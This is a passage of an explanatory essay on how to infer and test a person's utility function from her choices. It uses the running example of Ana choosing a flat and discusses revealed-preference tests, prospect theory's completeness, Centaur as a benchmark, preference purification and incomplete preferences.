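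Failing the test doesn't rule out a stable utility function either, because GARP assumes that people never make mistakes. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who had a fixed utility function but chose according to the Boltzmann model, and low values of the rationality parameter β produce many contradictions. Ana's index of 0.88 refutes a model in which she never errs, but it may be what we should expect if she sometimes makes mistakes. To check, her friend should simulate choices from the fitted model, errors included, and see whether Ana's index is typical of the results.

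### Completeness and restrictiveness

Predicting new choices is a harder test because the friend has to commit to a particular utility function and rationality model. Stanley and colleagues compared the errors of the Utility Bayesian Model with those of random guessing, but that comparison doesn't show how much better any model could have done.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore use a measure they call completeness:

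completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A model with a completeness of 0 does no better than the naive rule, and one with a completeness of 1 captures everything predictable from the information in the data.

They applied this to an experiment in which people said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a lottery. For example, people valued a 95 per cent chance of winning 20 Swiss francs, and otherwise nothing, at 15.16 francs on average. The naive rule predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout, which is 19 francs here. Over all 25 lotteries, this rule had a mean squared error of 98.3, a version of prospect theory had an error of 63.8, and the lowest achievable error was 61.9. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore 95 per cent, because it achieved 95 per cent of the possible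 reduction in error from the naive rule.

A score this high could mean that prospect theory describes people well, or that it would fit almost anything. To find out which, Fudenberg and colleagues measured the theory's restrictiveness. They generated 100 random sets of answers, requiring only that each value lay between the lottery's two prizes and that a clearly better lottery was never valued less than a worse one. They fitted the theory to each set, divided its error by the naive rule's error, and averaged the results. Restrictiveness is 0 if the theory fits every random set perfectly, as a universal model class would, and 1 if it never does better than the naive rule.

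This version of prospect theory has three adjustable parameters. One bends the value of money, so that each extra franc can count for less than the one before. The other two, which set the shape and the height of a curve, let people give a probability more or less weight than it deserves. The researchers also tested versions with fewer parameters:

| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
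| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Value of money and shape of the probability curve | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Shape and height of the probability curve | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full theory removes 95 per cent of the naive rule's error on real answers, but this is less impressive than it looks because it also removes 71 per cent on invented ones. The version that adjusts only the probability curve removes almost as much of the error on real answers and is much more restrictive, meaning that it fits invented answers far less well. For these lotteries, how people treat probabilities seems to matter more than the curvature of the value they place on money.

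Completeness depends on the naive rule. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, analysed the same 25 lotteries using the midpoint between the two prizes as the naive rule. The midpoint is a worse guess, so every theory improves on it by more, and the completeness of expected utility rises to 62 per cent.

Einsiedler also tested how well each theory predicts without being fitted to the data, by drawing its parameters at random from the range that earlier research suggests. Completeness fell from 97 to 64 per cent for prospect theory, but only from 62 to 52 per cent for expected utility. For a third theory, in which people dislike disappointment, it fell from 63 to 2 per cent, so nearly all that theory's success came from fitting. The parameter estimates for prospect theory aren't fully independent of the test, because they come from a review of 166 papers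 that includes this experiment, but one paper has little influence on the averages.

These scores mostly describe the average participant, but Ana's friend wants to predict one person. Even the lowest achievable error, about 62, corresponds to a typical miss of 8 francs, because people value the same lottery differently. When Einsiedler fitted the theories to individuals, prospect theory still did best, but expected utility did worse than a rule that used no information about the person.

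### Flexible models as a benchmark

With only 25 lotteries and many answers to each, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by using the average answer to each lottery as the prediction. This doesn't work for choices that rarely repeat, such as those between flats. For those, they can train a very flexible model on a lot of data and see how well it predicts. If a utility-based model predicts equally well, there is probably little left for it to explain.

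*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles in 2021. The network recovered the curve that prospect theory uses for gains and losses, but it also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. In particular, the value people gave to an outcome depended on its context.

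Marcel Binz and colleagues extended the approach from gambles to many kinds of experiment. They further trained a large language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, described in ordinary English. The resulting model, Centaur, published in 2025, predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for each task. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), it also did better on tasks not in its training data.

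Centaur has no explicit utility function, so Ana's friend can't use it to find out what she wants. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence that a model works as they do. These are good objections to treating Centaur as an explanation, but it can still be used as a benchmark, which only has to predict behaviour.

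A more serious worry for a benchmark is that Centaur may predict well for the wrong reasons. Two groups of critics reported that it keeps most of its accuracy when they delete the task instructions or leave only the participant's earlier choices. A model could do this by relying, for instance, on people's tendency to repeat their choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on smaller models they had trained on the same data. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic text, the models lost 76 per cent of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. At least in these models, a participant's past choices can't account for most of the accuracy.

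Oh and Gobet also found that a model over a hundred times smaller than Centaur can predict new participants' choices in familiar experiments just as well. On average, their eight main models assigned a probability of 58 to 60 per cent to the choice a participant actually made. Such similar results from models of very different sizes suggest that they are near a limit, though the limit could come from the training method rather than from people.

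The models did much worse on 18 experiments of kinds they had not been trained on. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on human choices. This was a hard comparison, since many of the fourteen were much smaller. Still, Oh and Gobet conclude that these models are a trustworthy benchmark only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on, which do not include choosing a real flat.

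A benchmark can also help researchers improve a simpler model. *Centaur* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between options rated by several experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model to explain the participants' behaviour and turned its explanation into a formula, which fitted the choices better than weighing all the ratings, counting them equally, or using take-the-best. In every choice that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not, people had taken an option with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. After the researchers allowed for this, the formula fitted as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand. A model needs a fresh test after researchers revise it to fit choices it had failed to predict.

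A more recent system automates much of this work. Oh and Gobet report that Milena Rmus and colleagues had a language model write psychological models as short computer programs, and that these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-designed models. So a model that people can understand need not predict worse than an opaque one.

### What past behaviour says about new situations

Ana's friend may need to predict what she would do in circumstances she has never faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far anyone can do this. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that acts on beliefs about causes and effects. They start with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the agent's utility function, and the agent always maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects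 of its actions in the situation where it was observed.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure affects how well each one works. In 40 per cent of the patients seen so far, blood pressure is good. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

| | Success of treatment A | Success of treatment B |
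| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients seen so far | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with the second set will choose treatment A. The observer can't tell which set the AI has, because the data don't show what would have happened to the other 60 per cent of patients if their blood pressure had been good.

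Past behaviour is more informative when the new situation resembles the old one. Among patients whose blood pressure was already good, treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time. If these patients made up 90 per cent of those seen so far, treatment B would succeed at least 35 percentage points more often in the new situation, whatever the AI believed about the rest, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment A. With these success rates, the observer can be sure only if such patients make up more than two-thirds of those seen so far.

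Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows something has changed, but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Relaxing the other assumptions makes prediction harder still. If the agent only notices differences in utility above a certain size, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap before ruling anything out. If the agent's goal is only correlated with the one the observer measured, the range of possible behaviour widens, and if no correlation is known, the observer can't predict anything.

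These are worst-case results, since they allow for any beliefs that fit the data, however strange. People's beliefs are usually easier to work out, and the friend can ask about them. But the results explain how a prediction can fail even when the friend is right about Ana's goals and her limits. If she moves to a city she has never visited, which flat she chooses will depend on how reliable she expects the trains to be.

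### Finding the part that failed

A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the utility function or the rationality model is wrong. Changing something that should affect only one of them helps show which. Giving Ana more time, or presenting the same flats in a different order, should change her errors but not her goals. Offering her flats that differ only in their morning light makes the choice easy and tests whether she cares about light.

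| What the friend observes | Where the fault probably lies |
| --- | --- |
| Ana keeps rejecting dark flats that the model rates highly, even when she has plenty of time | The utility function, which leaves out light |
| Her choices are consistent before she has a child and consistent afterwards, but contradict each other when combined | The utility function, which assumes fixed weights |
| Her contradictions become rarer when she has more time | The rationality model, which underestimates the effect of haste |
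| She favours whichever flat comes first on the list | The rationality model, which ignores order |
| The model often errs, but no flexible model trained on the same information does better | Perhaps neither, because the information doesn't determine her choice |
| The model works in her own city but fails in a new one | Perhaps neither, because the friend is wrong about what she expects there |

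These are the most likely explanations, but each has exceptions. With more time, Ana may make fewer mistakes, but she may also discover what she likes. A preference for the first flat on the list could be a real goal if she enjoys finishing quickly. No experiment of this kind can show that a model is wrong if it reverses both her goals and her way of pursuing them.

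## What the fitted model says about a person's preferences

Even if the friend's model passes these tests, Ana's choices alone can't separate her goals from her errors. Before telling her that the model's utility function describes what she wants, the friend needs some other reason to believe it does. Facts about the brain might provide one.

### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety organisation called the Singularity Institute, suggested that people may have a utility function that isn't apparent from their behaviour. He drew on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who had worked with Nathaniel Daw and others on how the brain values actions. In the theory Muehlhauser used, three systems assign values to actions, and all three influence the final choice.

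The model-based system learns how the world works and searches through the consequences of each action. Ana uses it when she works out that a new tram line will bring the outer flat within half an hour of her office. Planning everything this way would take far too much computation.

The model-free system stores how well each action has turned out in the past and chooses between actions by looking up those values. It is fast, but it doesn't represent the outcome itself. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese would keep pressing after someone poisoned the cheese, because the stored value of pressing would be the same. Similarly, Ana might get off the bus at her old stop a week after moving.

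The Pavlovian system consists of innate tendencies to approach some things and withdraw from others. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger arranged for food to move away from chicks when they approached it and towards them when they backed off, but the chicks kept running after it.

Habit could hide a person's utility function. Suppose Ana's planning gives the tram a value of 3 and her usual bus a value of 2, but habit adds 2 to the bus. She takes the bus because its total is 4 against the tram's 3. A modeller who fitted one utility function to her journeys would conclude that she prefers the bus. If the modeller could measure and subtract the effect of habit, they would find that she prefers the tram.

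Muehlhauser was inclined to regard the model-based system's values as his own and the other two systems as approximations to it that require less computation. He presented this as a possibility, because nobody knew how the three systems combine or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function.

Researchers can partly separate planning from habit. In an experiment that Daw and colleagues published in 2011, each first choice led to one of two places 70 per cent of the time and to the other place 30 per cent of the time. Participants then chose again and could win money. If someone won after an unlikely move, a person acting from habit would tend to repeat the first choice because it paid off, while a person who was planning would tend to switch to the other first choice because it more often led to the place where they won. People's behaviour was a mixture of the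 two. But brain activity that earlier theories had linked to the habit, or model-free, system also reflected the values used in planning, or model-based values, so the two systems do not seem to work separately.

### Where the planner gets its values

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes compares two experiments on rats that raise a further difficulty. In one, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, a stick came out of the wall just before a device sprayed extremely salty water into a rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the stick. The researchers then injected them with chemicals that made them feel severely salt-deprived for the first time. Almost at once, the rats ran to the stick and gnawed at it.

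In the other experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, only those that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

The salt-deprived rats immediately valued something they had always found disgusting, while the thirsty rats had to learn from experience that sugar water would satisfy them. Byrnes thinks the term "model-based" obscures this difference. Dayan and Berridge used it in a 2014 paper for both the response to salt and planning. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit outside the cortex makes salt attractive to an animal that lacks it, whereas planning relies on a model of the world that the cortex learns. He also objects to separating habits from plans, because he thinks the same learned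 model produces both.

Byrnes offers this as a framework and doesn't try to prove it against its rivals. He admits that such experiments are hard to interpret, since the rats may, for example, have been slightly short of salt at some point in their lives. But if he is even roughly right, a modeller can't find a person's goals by keeping the planner and removing everything else, because something other than the planner that works out how to get salt makes salt worth getting.

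Muehlhauser reported a similar worry from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suspected that someone would discard the two simpler systems and then discover that love and friendship had been in them. The systems also developed together, so the planner's values may make sense only together with the others. If Ana's planning undervalues a friendly neighbourhood because her immediate liking for it usually makes up the difference, the planner's values alone would misrepresent her.

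In one of Dickinson's own experiences, it is hard to say which system was right. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, and he felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. His walk to the market suggests that he wanted watermelon, but his nausea suggests otherwise. The plan was based on no better information than the nausea, and the nausea came from wrongly associating watermelon with sickness caused by the wine.

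### Preference purification

Some economists try to recover a person's goals without looking at the brain. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and use these corrected choices to measure what is good for the person. This approach is called preference purification, after a phrase of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises it.

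A method by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues is an example of purification. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's contradictory answers to earlier questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, which gives a utility function and numbers for how far the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. The doctor keeps the utility function but treats the distortion and overweighting as errors, and resets those numbers to the values they would have without them. The doctor then picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

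This procedure requires knowing which parts of the model are errors. Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could sell it for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Psychologists can explain the gap by pointing out that losing a mug attracts more attention than failing to gain one. But this doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

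Working out what a person would choose if they reasoned perfectly might not reveal what they prefer. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. If Joe's reasons favour fruit, SuperReasoner will take fruit wherever it is displayed. But Joe's reasons may not settle whether health or pleasure matters more here. SuperReasoner can then take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. SuperReasoner could also adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but that preference would be arbitrary and would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

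Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychology describes only the shell. We have no reason to expect slow, reflective thinking to produce a complete set of preferences by itself, because it evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty. This is an objection to a common defence, which identifies the agent with slow thinking and the shell with fast thinking, and it applies equally to Muehlhauser's model-based system.

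The critics accept that some choices are mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably assume they would rather pay less. Ana made a similar mistake when she misread an advertisement, since she would have rejected the flat if she had read it correctly.

Cases like these suggest a way to defend purification without assuming an inner rational agent. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) proposes that we understand purified preferences as the ones a person should have, given their underlying desires, whether or not they already have them. When Ana misreads the advertisement, her desire for a short commute is real, and a preference against that flat follows from it even if she never forms one. Hausman has also disputed the claim that purified preferences have no psychological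 basis. Sugden still maintains that most work of this kind relies on an inner rational agent.

Thoma's version works only if the underlying desires determine a single set of preferences, and Thoma argues that they often don't, partly because desires can be vague. Suppose Ana wants a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so she is indifferent between any two flats that differ in only one handle. But after enough replacements, she clearly prefers the last flat to the first. Her preferences violate transitivity, and her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine which handle should make the difference.

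Another reason, which Simon had already raised, is that people may have no fixed weights for combining their desires. If Ana wants space, a short commute and a park nearby, and simply counts advantages, she can go round in circles:

- She prefers a medium flat with a short commute, far from a park, to a small flat with a medium commute near one, because it is better on size and commute.
- She prefers a large flat with a long commute, at a medium distance from a park, to the medium flat, because it is better on size and park.
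- She prefers the small flat to the large one, because it is better on commute and park.

Thoma grants for the sake of argument that Ana ought to have consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that a modeller can measure what is good for her as though she already had them. She could become consistent in several ways, and neither expected utility theory nor her desires determine which. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for inferring a precise measure from the demand for precise preferences.

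A planner who makes this mistake may treat one of Ana's two favourite flats as the correct one and interfere with a choice that did her no harm. The planner's own values can also enter unnoticed. Advocates of "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, often assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and Bleichrodt's method imposes a particular attitude to risk. There may be good reasons to favour health, but the planner should present them as reasons, not as a discovery about what people want.

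### Bernheim and Rangel's alternative

A researcher can avoid these assumptions by making claims only about what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank option *x* above option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They describe each decision by its menu and its ancillary conditions. These conditions are features, such as the order of the options or the time of the decision, that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate it. If changing them reverses the choice, they leave the two options unranked.

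The method never produces a circular ranking, such as one that puts flat A above B, B above C, and C above A. That ranking would imply that Ana never takes A when C is available, B when A is available, or C when B is available. If she were offered all three and had to take one, any choice would contradict it.

This holds even if her choices between pairs of flats are circular. Suppose she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are available. The method ranks A above B and B above C, but it does not rank A against C, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other method ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

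Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification. Like purification, it lets researchers first discard choices they consider unreliable, for example because the person couldn't process the information. But it doesn't require an inner agent, so when Joe switches between cake and fruit, Bernheim and Rangel don't have to say which he truly prefers.

Researchers can disagree about which choices to discard. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch. A researcher might discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorted them, or the after-lunch choices because people who have just eaten can't imagine being hungry. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choice patterns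 alone can't settle such disputes. Their method allows a researcher to keep both sets of choices and rank neither kind of snack above the other.

A more serious limitation is that people can make the same mistake every time. If Ana avoids the suburbs only because she has never tried living there, the method will still rank every suburban flat below the alternatives. The researcher would need evidence other than her choices to notice the mistake.

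### Preferences that people form when asked

The mug experiment suggests that people sometimes have no exact value in mind until someone asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported stronger evidence for this in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in one experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

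Slovic and others attribute the reversal to the kind of answer people have to give. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. If this is right, neither answer is simply a report of a value the person already held. Sotala's use of decision field theory, in which choices depend on shifting attention, led to a similar doubt.

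This evidence is compatible with people having some preferences before they are asked. No question about prices would make Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants prefer a small prize to a large one with the same chance of winning. In the pattern Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called coherent arbitrariness, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, but their later answers are consistent with the first one. Someone who starts with a high price for one bottle of wine will put a still higher price on a better bottle. A modeller can therefore learn that the person likes the second bottle more, even if the prices depend on the starting number.

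A modeller who believes that people form preferences when asked should still look for the desires behind those preferences. Ana's wish for space and her dislike of commuting may be stable even though the weight she gives each one changes with the question.

### Sub-agents and sets of utility functions

A model can represent Ana's changing weights by treating her as several sub-agents, each with its own utility function. Economists have modelled self-control this way, with a far-sighted sub-agent who wants to save and a short-sighted one who wants to spend. Infante and colleagues accept that such a model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical about applying it to everyday inconsistency.

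A model that divides a person into sub-agents can fit any pattern of choices. Suppose Ana picks one flat from every possible menu drawn from a set of five. However she chooses, we can invent one sub-agent for each flat, who likes that flat best and takes charge whenever Ana picks it. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proved in 2002 that four sub-agents are always enough. So the description has little content unless something independent of the choice, such as the time of day, determines which sub-agent is in charge.

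If we know what puts each sub-agent in charge, we can ask what all the sub-agents agree on. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking they propose matches the sub-agents' unanimous preferences if each ancillary condition is paired with one utility function and can occur with every menu. The result holds whether or not the sub-agents correspond to anything in the brain.

The same mathematics applies to a single person with incomplete preferences, who for some pairs of options neither prefers one to the other nor is exactly indifferent between them. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if we drop completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and keep the others in a suitable form, a set of utility functions replaces the single one. The person likes gamble *p* at least as much as gamble *q* if and only if *p*'s expected utility is at least as high as *q*'s under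 every function in the set.

Suppose that *c*, Ana's attribute weight on commuting time, is 0.5 on ordinary days and 1 after an annoying journey. She sees no reason to trust one kind of day more than the other. Her friend therefore uses every value from 0.5 to 1:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Score if *c* = 0.5 | Score if *c* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central | 40 m² | 15 minutes | 32.5 | 25 |
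| Outer | 60 m² | 45 minutes | 37.5 | 15 |
| Slightly larger outer | 62 m² | 45 minutes | 39.5 | 17 |
| Remote | 55 m² | 50 minutes | 30 | 5 |
| Canal | 50 m² | 20 minutes | 40 | 30 |

The scores change linearly with *c*, so a flat that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. The friend can therefore be confident, without knowing *c*, that the canal flat is the best and the remote flat is the worst. The friend can't rank the central and outer flats without knowing *c*, because the outer flat scores higher at 0.5 and the central flat scores higher at 1.

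Ana is not indifferent between the central flat and the outer one. If she were, two extra square metres would make her prefer the outer flat. But she still doesn't rank either above the other, even though she clearly prefers the larger outer flat to the original outer flat. Her friend can use small improvements like this as a test. If they don't change Ana's mind or make her decision any easier, her preferences are probably incomplete rather than tied.

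A range of weights can also mean that Ana has an exact *c* which her friend doesn't know. In that case, if all values from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, the friend should use the average, 0.75. The central flat is then a better bet than the outer one, by 28.75 to 26.25. But if Ana has no exact weight, 0.75 is just a number the friend has picked. Seeing more choices made under the same conditions should help to distinguish the two cases, because it will narrow a range that comes from the friend's ignorance but not one that comes from Ana's indecision.

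A careless person with incomplete preferences can end up worse off. Ana could swap the slightly larger outer flat for the central one after a bad journey, then swap the central flat for the original outer one on an ordinary day. Each swap is reasonable under one of her weights, but she ends up with a flat two square metres smaller than the one she started with. Defenders of expected utility theory see such losses as a reason to settle on one weight. Ana can also avoid this loss by remembering what she has given up and refusing any flat that is worse than it under every weight.

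Researchers often fail to find incomplete preferences because they don't allow people to express them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who judge pairs of answers to help train a language model usually have to choose one, even when they can't compare the two. Letting them say so would help distinguish people who can't rank the answers from people who choose carelessly.

### Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against preferences as the foundation

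Describing someone with a set of utility functions still assumes that preferences are the basic description of what they want. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people form preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that a ranking of outcomes omits much of that content.

Suppose Ana turns down a flat because the landlord evicted a family to raise the rent, which she considers unfair. A modeller can add an attribute for unfairness and estimate its weight, but can't learn from the weight what makes something unfair. To predict how Ana would react to a landlord who lies about the deposit, or to advise her about one, a friend has to understand the concept of unfairness.

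Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them, and that rational people don't have to follow expected utility theory. Even if they did, the theory would place almost no limits on what they want, since someone can have consistent preferences for cruelty.

They favour describing people with models of bounded reasoning, representations that allow for incomplete preferences, and direct models of the values and reasons behind choices. For AI systems, they propose replacing the goal of satisfying preferences with standards suited to the system's social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Human professions already have such standards. An estate agent working for Ana should look for flats she would like, but should also tell her about damp she forgot to ask about, and shouldn't deceive a landlord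 for her even if she would prefer that.

A defender of utility models can accept much of this. The models in earlier sections already allow for limited reasoning, and a set of utility functions allows for values that Ana can't fully compare. A modeller can use preferences for prediction without believing they are fundamental, just as a weather forecaster can with air pressure.

Norms and reasons also leave some decisions open. If fairness favours one flat and a promise to live near her mother favours another, Ana still has to choose. A utility function makes the trade-off explicit, so her friend can test it against her other choices. A list of her reasons would not be enough to predict what she would do without an explanation of how she resolves such conflicts.

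These replies defend the model as a tool, but they don't show that satisfying someone's preferences is always right. A fitted utility function can't determine whether the friend should help Ana deceive a landlord, however well it fits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that this question needs an ethical argument.

### What a researcher can report

How much researchers can claim depends on the evidence behind the model. If they know only that it predicts new choices well, they can report a prediction, for example that Ana will take the central flat 70 per cent of the time after a bad journey. They should also report the conditions under which they tested the model. They don't need to decide whether the journey distorted her preferences or revealed them, and they shouldn't claim on this evidence that the utility function describes what she wants.

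A researcher who wants to say what would be good for Ana needs a reason to treat her choices as evidence of it. They can discard choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a misread advertisement. If the remaining choices fit several weights, they can report a range of utilities and the conclusions that hold throughout it. In Ana's case, they would conclude that the canal flat is best, that the remote one is worst, and that there is no basis for ranking the central flat above or below the outer one. They should also say whether the range comes from limited data or from Ana's own indecision, or that they can't tell.

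To report a preference that Ana endorses on reflection, modellers have to ask her to reflect. They could show her that she chose the outer flat on an ordinary day and the central flat after a bad journey, and ask whether she wants to change either choice. The statistician Leonard Savage did something similar after violating his own axioms in Allais's pair of choices. He rewrote the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, saw that the tickets whose prizes depended on his choice were the same in both cases, and decided that one of his original preferences had been wrong.

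In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many participants revised their choices to fit the rules, as Savage did. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than inconsistency alone, because the participants had accepted the rules themselves. But some people keep both choices, and a researcher who insisted that they revise one would be reporting the researcher's own preference for consistency.

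Reflection can also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Suppose Ana looks at her two choices, thinks about the journeys she will have to make, and settles on a weight of 0.8. The central flat then scores 28 and the outer one 24, and her friend can choose the central flat for her with her approval. Her friend still has no grounds for calling her earlier choice of the outer flat a mistake, because she had not settled on a weight when she made it.
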